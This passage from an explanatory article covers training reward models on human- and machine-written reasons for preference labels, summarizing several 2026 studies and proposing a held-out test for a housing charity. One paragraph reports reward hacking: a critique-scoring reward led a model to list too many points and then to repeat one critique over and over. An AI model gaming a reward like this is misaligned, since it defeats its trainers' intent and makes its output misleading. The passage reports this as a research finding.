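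Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also used HelpSteer3 reasons written by people, but edited them more heavily. GPT-5 split each one into separate points, removed repetition and discarded general remarks with no evidence behind them. The reward model lists its own reasons in order, and another language model matches them one to one with the human points. A wrong verdict earns nothing. For a right verdict, the reward is the average precision,

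$$R = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in M} P_k,$$

where $|H|$ is the number of human points, $M$ is the set of positions at which the model's list has a match, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If a person made three points and the model matches two of them with its first and third reasons, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/3 \approx 0.56$. If the matches come third and fourth, it is only 0.28. The model therefore has an incentive to put the reasons that people gave at the top.

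*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on reasons written by Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of three annotators into one judgement. For the other datasets, which have only labels, Gemini was given the label and had to explain why the preferred response was better. If the responses did not differ materially, it was told to justify the label with minor differences such as tone or formatting. The reward model being trained receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and another language model finds that its critique captures the decisive points of Gemini's reference, and 0 otherwise.

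All three teams compared their method with the same training on verdicts alone.

| Method and model size | Source of the reasons | Test | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, 7 billion | People, with predicted rewards where no human critique existed | Average of seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 14 billion | People, edited by GPT-5 | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
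| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 30 billion | People, edited by GPT-5 | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| R-Align, 14 billion | Gemini 3 Pro, partly from people's comments | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align, 14 billion | Gemini 3 Pro, partly from people's comments | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |

The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8% for its model, but that average omits one of the seven benchmarks, which the comparison model's average includes. The real gain is therefore just under two points, about 60% of what the printed averages suggest.

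The reward models also produced better chatbots. A chatbot trained with R-Align's 14-billion-parameter model as the judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 with a judge trained on verdicts alone and 59.1 with an untrained judge of the same size. Training the judge on verdicts alone therefore raised the average by only 0.3 points. Lai and colleagues also found that the quality of the resulting chatbots correlated only weakly with a judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 (0.37), but strongly with the share of pairs on which both its verdict and its critique were right (0.95). They compared only a handful of judges, several of them their own.

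These results are compatible with the HelpSteer2 experiment. In 2024 the model was trained to imitate the annotator's sentences, and most of the loss came from wording. The 2026 methods let the model choose its own wording, reward it for finding the same points as the annotator, and give no reward if its verdict is wrong. The newer base models had also already learned to reason at length before answering, which may help them use this kind of feedback.

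Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, take the idea further by turning reasons into a checklist for each pair. A language model first derives checklists from 12,000 human critiques, and a second model learns from these to write checklists for 48,000 pairs that have only labels. If a critique covers $m$ points correctly, misses $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

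A critique that covers three of five points and misses the other two scores 0.75. If it gets those two wrong, it scores 0.6. When every verdict in a batch is wrong, the model receives a list of the points that one of its critiques missed or misstated and tries again, without being told which response won. The method improved results on all seven benchmarks with both base models. The baselines included RM-NLHF and ordinary training on the human critiques. For four-fifths of the pairs, though, no annotator had given a reason, so the checklist contains only points a person might have mentioned.

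### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

A reason is faithful if it describes what produced the label, and useful if it helps a model predict labels on new pairs. Suppose one of the housing charity's annotators picks an answer because it is long and looks thorough, but writes that they picked it because it gives the deadline for replying to the landlord. That reason is not faithful, but it is useful if tenants generally prefer answers that give the deadline, because a reward model that learns to favor such answers will predict new labels better. "I liked the longer one" could be faithful but useless, because the model would have learned about length from the labels anyway.

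The strongest evidence that the two differ comes from control experiments in which Yang and colleagues changed the explanations but kept the images, labels and network the same.

| Text in the second loss | Accuracy on image edits |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Descriptions of the images | 82.3% |
| Explanations shuffled between examples | 68.3% |
| Explanations written without seeing the score | 84.0% |
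| Explanations written to fit the score | 85.1% |

Image descriptions that contained no judgments gave about half of the full improvement. Explanations that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the human scores gave about four-fifths. GPT-5 could not have been reporting why people gave those scores, but it pointed out relevant features of the images, and this was enough to produce most of the improvement.

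The theory that Just and colleagues offer for their method leads to the same conclusion. They measure how informative a reason is by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label once the prompt and responses are known:

$$I(Z; R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid S, R),$$

where $Z$ is the label, $R$ the reason, $S$ the prompt with its two responses, and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. Nothing in this quantity depends on what caused the label. A reason that opens with "Response 1 is better" leaves no uncertainty at all, so it scores as high as possible even if the rest is invented.

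Better accuracy after training on reasons is therefore not evidence that annotators know their own criteria. In three of the studies, the gains came from reasons written by models that had no access to anyone's criteria. Nor does a poor result show that annotators lack this knowledge. The HelpSteer2 annotators may have understood their criteria very well, since the set sentence and the loss can explain most of the poor result.

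People's reasons can still contain information that a model lacks. An annotator can correctly notice that an advertisement leaves out the product's name, whether or not that decided their choice. The RM-NLHF team collected 49 critiques that it had marked as right or wrong. GPT-5-mini classified only 49% of them correctly by itself, but 86% when it compared their main points with those in a human critique. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, even the best models listed about 40% of the points that people had made.

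Machine-written reasons have their own advantage because they usually come from a larger model. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on Gemini 3 Pro's explanations may simply be acquiring some of Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge. *RationalRewards* (2026), on image generation, includes a control for this, comparing training on explanations tied to preference labels with training on the same amount of the larger model's ordinary output. None of the three 2026 studies of critiques compared human and machine-written reasons for the same pairs, so they don't show whether it is worth paying people to write reasons.

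### Learning the style of a justification

When written reasons share stock phrases, a model can easily learn to sound like a careful annotator without checking anything. Just and colleagues found that a chatbot learned faster from general reasons, which praised qualities such as clarity and directness, than from reasons that discussed details of the responses. They suggest that general reasons transfer more easily from one example to the next. But a phrase that fits almost every winning response gives a model little information about any one of them.

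In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons vaguer. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included human points, the share fell to almost zero, partly because GPT-5 had removed general remarks from the reference lists, which left vague reasons with nothing to match. On creative writing, which the training had not covered, including human points raised agreement with people's points only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while training on verdicts alone reduced it to 16.8%.

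A model can still game a reward based on the content of its critiques. When the RM-NLHF team rewarded critiques for covering as many of the person's points as possible, the model produced far too many points. With F1, which penalises extra points, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique over and over, and the team had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition. R-Align can make the opposite mistake and reject a sound reason because it differs from the reference. Lai and colleagues think this is rare because strong models mostly agree with the references. But Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and judged the agreement, so a sound reason that it tends to miss would count as an error.

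To test whether a model uses the content of reasons or only their style, researchers usually shuffle the reasons among examples. If the model does just as well, it was not using the content. In the image experiment, shuffled explanations were worse than none. Similarly, Just and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on shuffled reasons won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the originals. These results show that content matters, but they may exaggerate how much, because a shuffled reason often supports the wrong response and so contradicts the label. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found a milder effect when the explanations were examples in a prompt. Swapping them within a dataset had mixed effects, whereas explanations from a different dataset consistently lowered accuracy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing a model what kind of explanation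 the task calls for.

Researchers can also shuffle the reasons after training. In a synthetic task with eight possible answers, *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) pairs each reason with a random claim and checks whether the model still connects the two. Accuracy fell to about one in eight, the level of guessing, so the model had been using the content. Researchers can test a reward model by introducing a factual error into the winning response, such as the wrong notice period in an answer to a tenant. A model that checks content should mention the error and often switch its verdict, whereas one that has learned only the style will keep calling the answer clear and accurate.

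### A held-out comparison

The 100 hours that the housing charity's annotators spent on its 2,000 reason forms would have paid for 3,000 more labels. To find out whether the reasons were worth collecting, the charity can train the same base model in five ways:

- on the labels alone, with ordinary regularisation;
- on the labels and 3,000 additional ones;
- on the labels and the annotators' reasons;
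- on the labels and the same reasons, shuffled only among pairs where the same response won, so that no reason contradicts its label;
- on the labels and reasons from a language model that saw the responses but not the labels.

All five models should then predict the labels given to new questions by annotators who never saw the reason form. If the annotators' reasons do no better than the shuffled ones, the model has learned only their style. If they do no better than the language model's reasons, the charity can stop paying for them. If they beat both but do worse than the additional labels, they are useful, but the charity could have bought the same benefit more cheaply. The test should also include the lawyer-checked pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate, to check whether a model is just rewarding length.

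The charity will need a large test. If two of the models disagree on 15% of pairs, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.15}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}900.$$

With the 1,000 pairs it set aside earlier, it could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more.

The charity could also look for evidence that annotators know their criteria by comparing one annotator's reasons with her colleagues', as Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with observers' guesses. It would give a model 50 of her labels with her reasons and have it predict her next 100 labels, then repeat this with the same 50 labels but with reasons from colleagues who had made the same choices. If her own reasons led to better predictions, they would contain something about her that her colleagues could not supply.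 They might still describe her general tastes rather than what decided any particular label, which only editing the responses can test.
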